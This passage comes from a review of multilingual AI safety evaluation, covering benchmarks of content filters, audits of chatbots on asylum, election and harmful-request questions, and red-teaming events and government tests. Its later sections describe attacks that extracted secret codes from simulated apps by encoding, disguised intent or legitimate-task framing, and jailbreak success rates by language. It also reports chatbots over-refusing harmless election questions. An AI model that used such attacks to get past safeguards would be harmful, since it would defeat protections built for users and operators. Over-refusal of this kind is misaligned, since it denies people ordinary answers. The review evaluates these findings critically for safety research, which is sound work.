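| PolyGuard | 67 | 22 | 21 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46 | 46 | 47 | 45 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 30 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
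| OpenAI moderation service | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The small Llama Guard 3 model flagged harmful and harmless requests about equally often, so its verdicts were no better than chance. Yet its F1 on direct requests was 0.48, almost the same as the 0.50 of the larger Llama Guard 3. On disguised requests, F1 alone would rank the small model above PolyGuard (0.47 versus 0.34), even though PolyGuard does distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

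The comparison favours the top two filters, because Zhao and colleagues gave them the relevant rule with each request. The other filters used only their own categories, which probably leave out many of the company duties that BabelSafe covers.

BabelGuard also trained on requests based on the same rules, and it caught 92% of disguised violations even when it was not given the rule. Zhao and colleagues kept a tenth of the rules out of the first stage of training. After that stage, the model caught 56% of disguised violations of those rules when it was not given the rule and 72% when it was. gpt-oss-safeguard's recall on the whole test was also 72%, so BabelGuard's large lead may come mostly from having trained on the rules.

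Answers were hard for every filter to classify. BabelGuard caught 49% of the unsafe answers, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 44%. Some of the answers they missed may have disputable labels, since individual human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels on only 72.6% of answers, compared with 88.1% of direct requests.

BabelGuard's F1 varied little across languages, from 0.95 to 0.99 on direct requests. But Zhao and colleagues report results by language only for their own filter. They also tested no low-resource languages, so BabelGuard's F1 may not be as consistent in the languages where other filters perform worst.

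### Related training and test data

Many of these results come from test data that closely resemble the training data. PolyGuard's training and test sets both draw on WildGuardMix. CREST and CultureGuard were trained on versions of Aegis 2.0 and tested on versions of its test set. BabelGuard was trained partly on PolyGuard's and CultureGuard's data, and its tests include their benchmarks.

This is legitimate because the training and test items are different, but they share topics, writing style and ideas about what is harmful, so a filter may do worse on messages from real users. Such training can give a filter an advantage on the benchmark. For example, the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 trained on about a million of PolyGuard's training conversations and then reached an F1 of 83.1 on the answers in PolyGuardPrompts, five points above the best other filter that Lenin and colleagues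 list.

*HaloGuard 1.0* says that its training data and PolyGuardPrompts share no English source, but it also lists 49,550 WildGuard records among the examples used as style guides for its training prompts or as difficult cases. The training data and the benchmark are therefore less independent than the paper suggests.

Most developers also test their own filters, and small leads can disappear when someone else does the testing. Joshi and colleagues found that CultureGuard beat PolyGuard, with an average F1 of 84.2 to 83.1. Zhao and colleagues used a different mix of tests and found PolyGuard ahead, 0.77 to 0.76. Their own BabelGuard averaged 0.82, but its lead over PolyGuard was statistically significant on only four of the eight tests.

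Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the papers use the same benchmark. On RTP-LX, PolyGuard's F1 was 0.81 in *OpenGuardrails*, 0.87 in Joshi and colleagues' test of nine languages, and 0.96 in Zhao and colleagues' test. The choice of languages probably explains part of the difference, since some papers describe RTP-LX as having 28 languages and others 38.

Joshi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.41 and a recall of 0.27 for Llama Guard 3 on XSafety, while Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 0.23. The second F1 is much closer to the first team's recall than to its F1, so the two teams may be using "F1" for different metrics.

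### Errors in the labels

Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases in which its filter had disagreed with the labels of English benchmarks and concluded that the label was wrong in 51.5%, the filter was wrong in 45.6% and the rest were unclear. Most of the wrong labels marked harmless prompts as "harmful", such as a request for a joke about men or a plan for world domination. Astroware judged 77% of the prompts that the filter had apparently missed to be harmless, but found only 3% of the filter's apparent false alarms to be justified.

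Correcting the labels raised the smaller model's F1 from 90.9 to 95.3 and cut its rate of missed harmful prompts from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of the examples are convincing, and few people would want a filter to block the joke. But Astroware judged the labels by the same written rules it had used to create the filter's training data, so a filter that had learned those rules well was likely to be judged right in many of the disputed cases.

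The review also covered only cases where the filter disagreed with the label. If a harmless prompt had a "harmful" label and the filter flagged it, the case counted as a success and nobody looked at it. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected scores conservative, but rechecking only a filter's failures will nearly always raise the filter's score. A fairer check would also include a random sample of the successes, judged by people who had not built the filter.

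Translation multiplies such errors, since one mislabelled English prompt can become 17 mislabelled prompts in a test like PolyGuardPrompts, all of which will appear to confirm one another. Translation can also make a correct label wrong, as when "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car" in MultiJail. For HaloGuard 1.0, Astroware deliberately copied the English labels to the translations instead of labelling each language separately. CultureGuard checks its labels only in English, so the check cannot show how a Thai or Hindi speaker would judge the text.

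Label errors that are the same in every language affect comparisons between languages less than they affect absolute scores. They cannot explain why WildGuard does so much worse in Arabic than in English on translations of the same prompts. Errors introduced by translation distort such comparisons more, and finding them requires native speakers to check the labels as well as the wording.

### Mixed-language messages

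Many people mix languages when they write, as in Hinglish (Hindi and English) or Taglish (Tagalog and English). Each message in the training data for HaloGuard 1.0 is in one language, so according to the paper, the data cover mixed-language attacks only partly.

The usual test of filters on mixed-language text is CSRT, a set of 315 prompts. Bansal and Mishra report an F1 of 92.5 for the larger version of CREST, 90.6 for PolyGuard, 76.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 53.1 for DuoGuard, a small filter. Training in many languages may help with mixed-language text, although the filters also differ in other ways. CSRT consists of red-teaming prompts, so it gives little idea of how often a filter would block harmless conversation in Hinglish.

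### Languages that commercial services cover

A claim that a filter "supports" a language can mean that the developer trained it on that language, tested it in that language, or only built it on a model whose training data included some text in that language. Bansal and Mishra say DuoGuard supports 29 languages, while Joshi and colleagues say it supports only four. Alibaba advertises support for 119 languages and dialects in Qwen3Guard, whereas PolyGuardPrompts covers 17 languages.

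Microsoft names the eight languages in which it trained and tested its commercial text filters. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had tested the new model behind its moderation service in 40 languages.

Zhao and colleagues provide some outside evidence on OpenAI's service. Its F1 score was 0.62 on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts and 0.76 on RTP-LX, compared with 0.89 and 0.96 for PolyGuard, which anyone can download. These scores combine all the languages in each test, so a customer with users in Thailand would still need to test the service on labelled Thai messages, including many harmless ones.

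## Audits of filters and chatbots in real use

Unlike a benchmark, an audit starts from a real task. The testers write down what a safe answer would be, then test the filter or product as people use it. This can reveal dangers that general categories of harm don't cover. For example, "contact your embassy" is usually good advice, but a political refugee who follows it may be caught by the government they fled.

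The same model can also behave differently in a chat window and through its API, the interface that other software uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT's chat window as through the API. With GPT-5, the differences were smaller and the chat window did worse. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model is at least as safe in the chat window as it is in API tests.

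### Three filters for asylum questions

The most detailed audit of filters grew out of a human evaluation of chatbots. The *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), a dataset from Taraaz, a non-profit that studies technology and human rights, contains 655 assessments of answers to refugees' questions, comparing English with Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. In one case, described in Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss could not see a doctor. In English, Gemini sometimes declined to list herbal remedies and urged medical care instead, but it never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish.

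Roya Pakzad, founder of Taraaz, and Daniel Nissani of Mozilla.ai wrote a policy for filters, in English and Farsi, based on the recurring failures. The policy requires answers to medical or legal questions to advise the user to consult a professional, and it prohibits answers that imply all refugees share the same background.

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three filters that can apply such a policy and explain their verdicts. FlowJudge scores answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe), and Glider scores them from 0 to 4. The third runs on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and only passes or fails an answer.

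Pakzad and Nissani sent 30 scenarios, each in English and Farsi, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small, and got 180 answers. Each filter judged every answer under both versions of the policy. One author, who is fluent in Farsi, also scored the answers. The table shows average scores.

| Answers | Human (1–5) | FlowJudge, English policy | FlowJudge, Farsi policy | Human (0–4) | Glider, English policy | Glider, Farsi policy |
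|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 4.53 | 4.83 | 4.96 | 3.62 | 2.62 | 2.00 |
| Gemini, Farsi | 4.31 | 4.72 | 4.68 | 3.55 | 2.00 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o, English | 3.93 | 4.16 | 4.56 | 3.06 | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4o, Farsi | 3.66 | 4.56 | 4.63 | 2.93 | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| Mistral, English | 4.10 | 4.20 | 4.86 | 3.30 | 2.46 | 1.26 |
| Mistral, Farsi | 3.55 | 4.65 | 4.82 | 2.36 | 2.06 | 1.68 |

The human scores were lower in Farsi than in English for all three models. FlowJudge's scores did not show this gap. Under the English policy, it scored GPT-4o's and Mistral's answers higher in Farsi than in English. Glider's average scores were 0.3 to 2 points lower than the human's.

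One person gave the human scores, and they are not perfectly stable. Gemini's answers were 0.22 points worse in Farsi on one scale and 0.07 points worse on the other, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference.

Both versions of the policy have the same meaning, so switching between them should not change a verdict. The switch moved Glider's score by at least two points for 78 of the 180 answers. It moved FlowJudge's score that much only three times, but FlowJudge gave nearly everything a high score, which left little room for large changes. GPT-5-nano's verdict flipped for 10% of Gemini's answers, 13% of GPT-4o's and 21% of Mistral's.

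GPT-5-nano marked 11 of Mistral's 30 English answers as failing under the English policy and three under the Farsi policy. The human grader failed none, but used a loose standard that let an answer pass with up to three violations.

Some of these changes may be random. Pakzad and Nissani ran Glider and FlowJudge only once. They ran GPT-5-nano three times but do not say how often its verdict changed between runs under the same policy. That rate is needed to separate the effect of language from random variation.

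The filters' explanations also contained clear mistakes. In one Farsi scenario, an asylum seeker in Croatia asks whether they can resist a demand to unlock their phone, and says they are thinking of buying a new phone and opening new accounts. GPT-5-nano failed Gemini's answer partly for describing burner phones and new accounts as ways to evade the police. Pakzad and Nissani say the filter had trouble separating the user's question from the answer it was supposed to judge.

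In another case, Glider criticised an answer for misusing several terms that did not appear in it. Hallucinations like this were more common when the policy or the answer was in Farsi.

Other errors came from a lack of information. When an Iranian in Milan asked how long they had to appeal a rejected asylum claim, the models answered around 15 or 30 days, and sometimes gave different figures in English and Farsi. FlowJudge could not look up the law, yet it rated an answer as factual and fully compliant.

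This led to a version of the filter that can search the web. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a trial of it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Thirty-five participants chose scenarios and policies and compared the filter's verdicts with and without search, which agreed 90% of the time. In one case, a search confirmed an answer's claims and raised its score. In another, it exposed an error and lowered the verdict from "pass" to "borderline".

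The 90% figure is weak evidence of whether search helps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used its tools about four times per run, but GPT-5-nano used them only 0.2 times per run, so its two versions were often the same filter in practice. Matching verdicts can also both be wrong. Pakzad plans further tests in English, Farsi and Spanish.

### Election questions in 2024

Auditors of public chatbots have less control over what they test. In spring 2024, in an early audit concerning the June European Parliament elections, the non-profit AI Forensics and the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur showed that chatbots would help plan disinformation campaigns. Microsoft and Google responded by blocking election questions in Copilot and Gemini.

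Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, in *Chatbots*, then tested how evenly the blocks worked. They wrote 100 questions that ordinary citizens might ask, half about the EU elections and half about the US presidential election. In July 2024 they put each question to Copilot twice in each of ten languages.

Copilot blocked 90% of the EU questions in English, 80% in Polish, 74% in Italian, 72% in French and 58% in Spanish, but only 28% in German and 20–30% in Dutch, Greek, Romanian and Swedish. The number of speakers cannot explain this order, since German has the most native speakers in the EU. The rate also varied with wording. Across five languages, Copilot blocked 81% of questions about the "European parliamentary" elections but 62% of those about the "Euro" elections.

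Gemini's app blocked 98 of 100 election questions in five languages, while ChatGPT had no special block for elections. Google had not added its block to the API, where Gemini models answered all ten English campaign-planning prompts.

Romano and colleagues treat more blocking as better, because Copilot had earlier made factual errors in about 30% of its answers to simple election questions. But many of the blocked questions were harmless, such as how to register to vote, so much of this blocking was over-refusal by the usual definition. English speakers got fewer false answers than German speakers, but also fewer correct ones.

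In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) repeated 50 EU questions in four languages three months later and found that the earlier results were out of date. Copilot's blocking rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was roughly 30% in all four languages. The gap between languages had closed because English speakers had lost most of the protection. Microsoft had not announced the change, and the researchers found it by chance.

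AlgorithmWatch found the opposite change on questions about German state elections, with the share blocked rising from about 35% in August 2024 to about 80% later. A single blocking rate for "Copilot in German" would therefore have been wrong within months, and might not have applied to a different election.

### Harmful requests to current chatbots

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested four chatbots in English and French in May and June 2026. They took six categories of harm, including self-harm, hatred and terrorism, from a Canadian online safety bill and defined ten harmful goals. A language model played a determined user who pursued each goal for up to 20 turns, and a separate model judged the answers. The table shows attack success rates in percent, each based on about 30 conversations.

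| Chatbot | API, English | API, French | App, English | App, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 57 | 33 | 43 |
| Gemini | 77 | 47 | 70 | 63 |
| Claude | 0 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta AI | no API | no API | 10 | 0 |

The choice of chatbot mattered far more than the language. Most of the differences between English and French are small enough to be due to chance, but Steel and colleagues consider the gap for Gemini's API too large for chance to explain. A gap that size would be unusual in a single comparison, but the table contains seven comparisons, and the 30 conversations are repeated attempts at only ten goals.

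The gap was also new to the Gemini model that Google released during the audit. Steel and colleagues had tested its predecessor in the same way and found rates of 57% in English and 60% in French. The overall rate hardly changed with the new model, but it was less safe in English and safer in French.

The attacking model wrote each message afresh, so the prompts were not matched across languages. If it argued less skilfully in French, that alone could make the chatbots look safer in French. Results also varied within the same language, with some attempts succeeding and others failing in 27% of the combinations of goal, language and system.

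French also has plenty of digital text, so the audit provides no evidence about languages with less of it, such as Telugu or Kiswahili. The computing costs of extending it would be low, since the API fees for the whole audit came to about $42.

### False claims and prejudice

Most other recent audits that compare languages test whether chatbots repeat propaganda or prejudice. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots in seven languages in January 2025. Its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) reports failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025) gives the lowest rate as 34%, for French. NewsGuard counts a non-answer as a failure, whereas AI Forensics counted a blocked question as a success, so the same refusal would affect a chatbot's results in opposite ways.

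*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a more recent NewsGuard audit, tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the news sources available in each language. But with only ten claims, a single claim that every chatbot repeated in Mandarin and none repeated in English would produce a gap of about this size.

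There is even less evidence on Russian propaganda. Euronews (2026) reports that Policy Genome audited six chatbots with seven questions and found that the language of the question affected how likely an answer was to contain propaganda.

*Lost in Translation*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a group that campaigns against antisemitism, compares chatbots' answers in English and Persian. In March 2026, the ADL put eight questions about antisemitism and the Iran war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, ten times in each language. All four identified antisemitism less readily when asked in Persian. When asked in English about "Jewlike" behaviour, Gemini called the term an antisemitic trope, but it usually treated the Persian question as one about political science.

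The examples are convincing, but ADL gives no rates for them. Its researchers read the Persian answers mainly in a machine translation by another Gemini model, and a native speaker checked only 20 of them. ADL also reports 800 answers, although its description of the test implies 640.

Audits of live products can be much larger when the answers are easy to mark. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 12,600 answers from six chatbots to questions about that day's BBC news. Every chatbot was least accurate on the Hindi questions, averaging 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other regional services. The study measured accuracy rather than safety, and each service had its own questions, so the Hindi ones may have been harder.

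### Finding the cause from outside

Outsiders can sometimes tell when a filter has blocked a question. When Copilot blocked an election question, it always showed the same stock sentence, and the web page marked that sentence differently from an ordinary answer. Romano and colleagues could therefore attribute these refusals to a filter separate from the model.

Chatbots usually give no visible sign that a filter has acted. In the Canadian audit, ChatGPT's app had a lower attack success rate than its API, but the difference could come from OpenAI's extra filters, the model or the app's hidden instructions. Steel and colleagues saw no explicit blocks, and the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that outsiders cannot verify that the app and the API run the same version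 of a model, even when the names match.

Meta AI's app was the only one that visibly blocked conversations on a large scale, in 87% of cases. It blocked harmless opening messages, before the attacker had asked for anything dangerous. Steel and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so Meta AI's good result in both languages may be partly due to blocking ordinary users.

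## Human red-teaming events in Asia

A few researchers or a language model wrote the prompts for the audits in the previous section. A red-teaming event brings together many people who know a language and its culture to try whatever they think will make a system fail. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media and technology regulator, has run two such events with testers from across Asia. In 2024 the testers looked for stereotypes in language models' answers, and in 2026 they tried to extract secret data from apps built on such models.

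### Stereotypes in nine countries

IMDA organised the first event with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In November 2024, 54 people from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam met in Singapore. Each country had five testers and one annotator, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), so 45 of the 54 tested the models. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December.

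The testers in Singapore used English and eight other languages: Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. Each team tested three of four models under code names. The four were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya 23 8B and AI Singapore's SEA-LION 9B. Only SEA-LION officially supported Malay, so the Malaysian and Singaporean teams each tested at least two models that did not. The version of SEA-LION that IMDA lists is a "base" model, which usually means it had no later training to follow instructions or refuse.

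Before the event, the participants discussed which prejudices matter most in their countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists caste in India, physical appearance in South Korea and a preference for older people in Vietnam, among others. IMDA settled on the five categories in the table below, the last of which was for problems specific to one country.

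IMDA told the testers to behave like ordinary users, not hackers. Testers flagged answers they considered biased and explained why, and an answer counted as a success only if an annotator agreed. IMDA's annotators graded the English answers, and each country's annotator graded those in the regional language. A success earned three points if it took one prompt, two if it took two, one if it took three, and none if it took more.

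| Category | English answers flagged | Accepted (%) | Regional answers flagged | Accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 218 | 47.2 | 352 | 69.6 |
| Geography and national identity | 180 | 48.9 | 330 | 64.8 |
| Race, religion and ethnicity | 207 | 55.6 | 298 | 63.8 |
| Socio-economic status | 145 | 46.2 | 281 | 66.2 |
| Specific to one country | 79 | 44.3 | 119 | 77.3 |
| All | 829 | 49.2 | 1,380 | 67.2 |

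The annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 flagged answers from the in-person event. Of these successes, 86.1% took a single prompt and 69.4% were in regional languages.

The first figure shows that people with local knowledge often don't need a long conversation to get a biased answer. But IMDA wanted material for a benchmark of single questions, so it awarded points in a way that encouraged participants to stop at one prompt. The share might have been much lower under other rules.

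The second figure depends largely on how much the testers submitted. Regional languages made up 62.5% of all flagged answers, so they would have made up 62.5% of the successes even if annotators had accepted the same share of them as of the English ones. IMDA suggests that the breakdown of successes by category could help developers decide where to strengthen safeguards, but the ranking also mostly reflects what the testers chose to work on. IMDA reports that gender bias accounted for the largest share of successes, 26.1%, but it also accounted for 25.8% of the submissions.

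The difference in acceptance rates, 67.2% against 49.2%, is more informative, but different people graded the two sets. The regional annotators belonged to the national teams whose answers they were grading, and those teams were competing for prizes. IMDA's method included a review of the annotators' work, but IMDA does not report how often annotators agreed with each other. According to the timetable, the English session came first, so the testers had two hours of practice before they switched languages.

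IMDA's table counts only the answers that testers had flagged, so neither rate is a failure rate. IMDA writes that 55.6% of "all prompts" on race, religion and ethnicity succeeded in English, but this leaves out prompts that produced nothing worth flagging, and IMDA does not report how many there were. The 927 successes in regional languages would mean a failure rate of 46% if testers sent 2,000 prompts in those languages, but 9% if they sent 10,000.

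This may explain an apparent contradiction. The teams from India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore said that harmful answers were easier to get in English, while the other five teams said they were easier to get in their own languages. Yet IMDA concludes that models did significantly worse in regional languages than in English, except in Mandarin and Hindi, and that would include Indonesian and Malay among the worse languages. A team might try many prompts in Malay before getting a biased answer, and its annotator might then accept most of the answers the team flagged. IMDA doesn't give success rates by country or model, which would help to test this explanation.

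Technical problems also affected the counts. Many teams found the testing platform buggy, and the Thai team complained that the models were slow and sometimes produced gibberish in Russian and other languages. In IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025), testers report that a model could give a harmless answer and then a harmful one to the same prompt.

The individual answers are the most valuable result, because a translated test would probably have missed many of them. In one story about three Singaporean prisoners, a model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The tester recognised local stereotypes about each group, which someone from another country might not have noticed.

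One such story is only weak evidence that the model is biased. A model that assigned the three names at random would produce the same match one time in six. Testers would need to request the story many times to find out whether the match appears more often than that.

Some of the accepted answers are also questionable. Thai testers gave a model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. This shows unfamiliarity with the idiom or deference to the user, which are different faults from prejudice. IMDA acknowledges that some prompts forced a choice between two groups, and that a model may simply have picked the first one mentioned.

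### Data leaks from simulated apps

For the second event, IMDA switched from testing models to testing apps because the public has the most contact with apps, according to one of its managers in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026). In January 2026, IMDA and the security company Terra Systems brought over 80 participants to Singapore from 14 countries: the original nine plus Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines. IMDA's full account, the *Challenge Report* (2026), followed in June and names 68 testers, so the figure of over 80 may include other people.

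Testers faced seven challenges, each based on a simulated app such as a chatbot, a vending machine assistant or an invoice processor. A tester succeeded by making the app reveal a secret code. This made scoring much more objective than in 2024, since nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. The testers had three hours, half for English and half for the same seven challenges in their regional language. The challenges covered twelve regional languages, and the partner institutes checked the machine translations.

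The apps ran on one of two fairly small open models, Google's Gemma 3 27B or a version of SEA-LION built on Gemma. IMDA assigned one model to each country, so different results for two regional languages may be due to the models.

The challenges also tested different skills. The easiest app had no meaningful safeguards, while another combined strict instructions, a keyword filter and a second model that checked for leaks. Some of the harder apps contained ordinary software flaws, and finding these depends more on security experience than on language. All the testers solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six solved all seven in both.

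IMDA sorted the attacks into four broad types. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent behind the wording or language | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Changing how the text is written or encoded | 21.6 | 52.5 |
| Using social or cultural conventions | 37.6 | 26.3 |
| Presenting the request as a legitimate task | 46.3 | 47.3 |

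Only the second row shows a very large gap, although GovInsider reports that the apps were "far more secure" in English. The fourth row shows almost no gap, and attacks that relied on social or cultural conventions worked better in English. The apps were not very secure in English either, since three of the four types of attack had success rates of 38–48%.

The averages are also difficult to interpret. The regional figures are averages of the countries' rates, but IMDA does not say whether it calculated the English figures the same way. Averaging rates can give a very different result from pooling all the attempts. For example, if one team succeeds in its only attempt and another in 10 of 100, the average of their rates is 55%, but only 11% of their combined attempts succeeded. IMDA does not publish the number of attempts or the rate for each country.

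It does not define an attempt either. If every prompt counted as an attempt, a rate of 48% would mean about one success for every two prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the most striking case from the event.

That case involves one tester and one app. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a summary of early observations, reports that the tester needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract the secret in English but got it immediately in Khmer. The June account gives 58 attempts in English and one in Khmer.

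The two accounts differ on what the tester typed. The first shows a simple question in Khmer and a more elaborate argument in English, whereas the second says the tester used the same generic question in both languages. If the first is right, the prompts differed as well as the languages. In the June account, the same Khmer question also failed in another run, when the app held a different code. The app seems to have been the easiest of the seven, so its lasting an hour in English is perhaps more surprising than its failing at once in Khmer.

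Luck could also produce such a pair. If each attempt had a 1 in 58 chance of success in both languages, a tester would succeed at the first attempt in Khmer and need at least 58 in English about once in 160 comparisons. The 68 testers and seven apps allowed up to 476 comparisons between English and a regional language. This calculation is too simple, because testers learn from failed attempts and some apps were much easier than others. But an extreme pair chosen from hundreds is poor evidence of the usual gap between English and Khmer, and IMDA gives no average for Khmer.

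Singaporean testers at the event found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English, so a literally translated test could make an app look safer than it is. The Vietnamese testers solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes, but Vietnamese prompts did not work as well on apps in other languages, such as Malay, so a weakness in one regional language may not exist in another.

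GovInsider describes a similar problem in a real product, a Thai bank's chatbot that was supposed to explain staff benefits. When testers asked it about the stock market in Thai, it named specific securities in a way that users could take as investment advice.

### Successful attacks as evidence

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red teaming that measures how often a system fails from red teaming that provides an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure is possible. The Singapore events are strong evidence of the second kind, because one verified leak proves that an app can leak, regardless of how the tester found it.

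Local knowledge makes such discoveries more likely. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 red-teaming practitioners, none of whom had collaborated on this work with experts outside computer science. IMDA's teams, by contrast, included linguists and sociologists. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that public events find harms that developers' own teams miss, and that other countries could easily adopt the Singapore method. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence or IMDA, so they are partly assessing their own project. They don't compare the event with an in-house team testing the same models, which would be the most direct evidence for their first claim.

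Success rates are harder to use because they depend on the testers as well as the system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this precise with two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that a test finds a harmful answer if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it finds one if the system is acceptably safe. If n independent tests all find nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe change by this factor:

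[(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a single clean test divides the odds by nine, and a successful attack multiplies them by q₁ ÷ q₀, which is also nine. If q₀ is instead 85%, a clean test reduces the odds by only a third, and a successful attack multiplies them by about 1.06. An expert who can break almost any app therefore provides little evidence about which apps are less safe, even though each success reveals a real weakness.

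An event that finds no harmful answers can be equally uninformative when such answers are rare. Kaur considers 520 prompts that all get harmless answers, and compares two possibilities: the model fails once in 1,000 prompts, or once in 2,000. The result multiplies the odds of the higher failure rate by 0.77, which is very weak evidence against it. If five testers found no problems with an app during one afternoon of testing in Lao, they would not have shown that it is safe in that language.

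A fair comparison of languages needs equal effort and the same requests in each, which is why the joint tests led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute use fixed prompts. The 2024 event may have produced some suitable data, because IMDA instructed testers to enter the same prompt in English and in their own language, side by side. However, its published results do not compare these pairs.

Comparing the pairs would still require care, because the instructions also suggested reusing prompts that had not produced a biased answer in the English session. Prompts chosen this way would make English look safer than it is, since some would have produced a biased answer on a second try in English. Running every prompt several times in both languages would remove much of this distortion while keeping the testers' local knowledge.

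## Joint and national tests by government bodies

Government institutes from several countries have also tested models together. They used the same prompts in every language, unlike the testers at the Singapore events, and native speakers checked the answers.

Government bodies run joint tests through a network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

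The network began with a pilot in late 2024 that measured ability rather than safety. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school maths and reading comprehension (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The US institute also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Kiswahili. However, the worked examples with each question were always in English, which may have lowered its scores in other languages.

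The three institutes tested the same model on the same maths questions, but their scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. This was because their code limited the length of answers and extracted the final result in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American institute's 96.4%. If each institute had tested a different language, they could easily have mistaken a gap like this for an effect of language.

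### Ten languages and 699 prompts

In the second exercise, Singapore's institute avoided this problem by running the tests for all ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the first results in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and Vij and colleagues later published the full account.

The exercise tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. A full set in one language has 699 prompts, a few of them harmless.

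| Category | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | CyberSecEval, a security benchmark from Meta |
| Privacy | 148 | AILuminate (100) and AnswerCarefully (48) |
| Intellectual property | 100 | AILuminate |
| Violent crime | 100 | AILuminate |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | AILuminate |

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, and AnswerCarefully is the Japanese dataset described earlier. Native speakers checked or corrected the translations, and each institute then graded the answers in one to three languages.

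The mean acceptability rate was 85.1% for Model A and 73.7% for Model B. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model is which. Model A scored above 80% in every language and Model B above 60%. Rates tended to be slightly lower in other languages than in English, even in widely written ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, but all stayed within about 10–15% of the English rate.

Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. Japan's institute also ran the tests itself and found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English.

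These rates probably exaggerate the danger in a finished product. The prompts typically give the model a rule, such as keeping a password secret, and then try to make it break the rule. Breaking the rule is not always harmful. For example, one prompt forbids technical subjects and then asks, in code, about the first Moon landing. The testers also put the rule and the attack into a single message, whereas products usually keep the developer's instructions separate from the user's text. Neither point explains why the results were so much worse in Japanese than in English, since the set-up was the same in both.

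The rate also depends heavily on the type of attack. In French, both models withstood over 90% of attacks of one type and only 20% of another, so a different mix of attacks could have produced a very different rate.

The overall mean likewise depends on the mix of categories. Jailbreaking prompts make up 36% of a full set. If a model scored 50% on jailbreaking and 95% on every other category, its overall mean would be 79% if all prompts counted equally and 86% if all categories did.

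Some languages did not get the full set of 699 prompts. Canada's institute translated 148 into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, and neither set included prompts on jailbreaking or violent crime. Its counts for Farsi imply that about 95% of the answers were acceptable, but that rate is a weak basis for comparing Farsi with a language that got all the prompts. Vij and colleagues write that languages with partial sets "may have been excluded" from the overall figures, so the two means may cover fewer than ten languages.

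### Privacy in English

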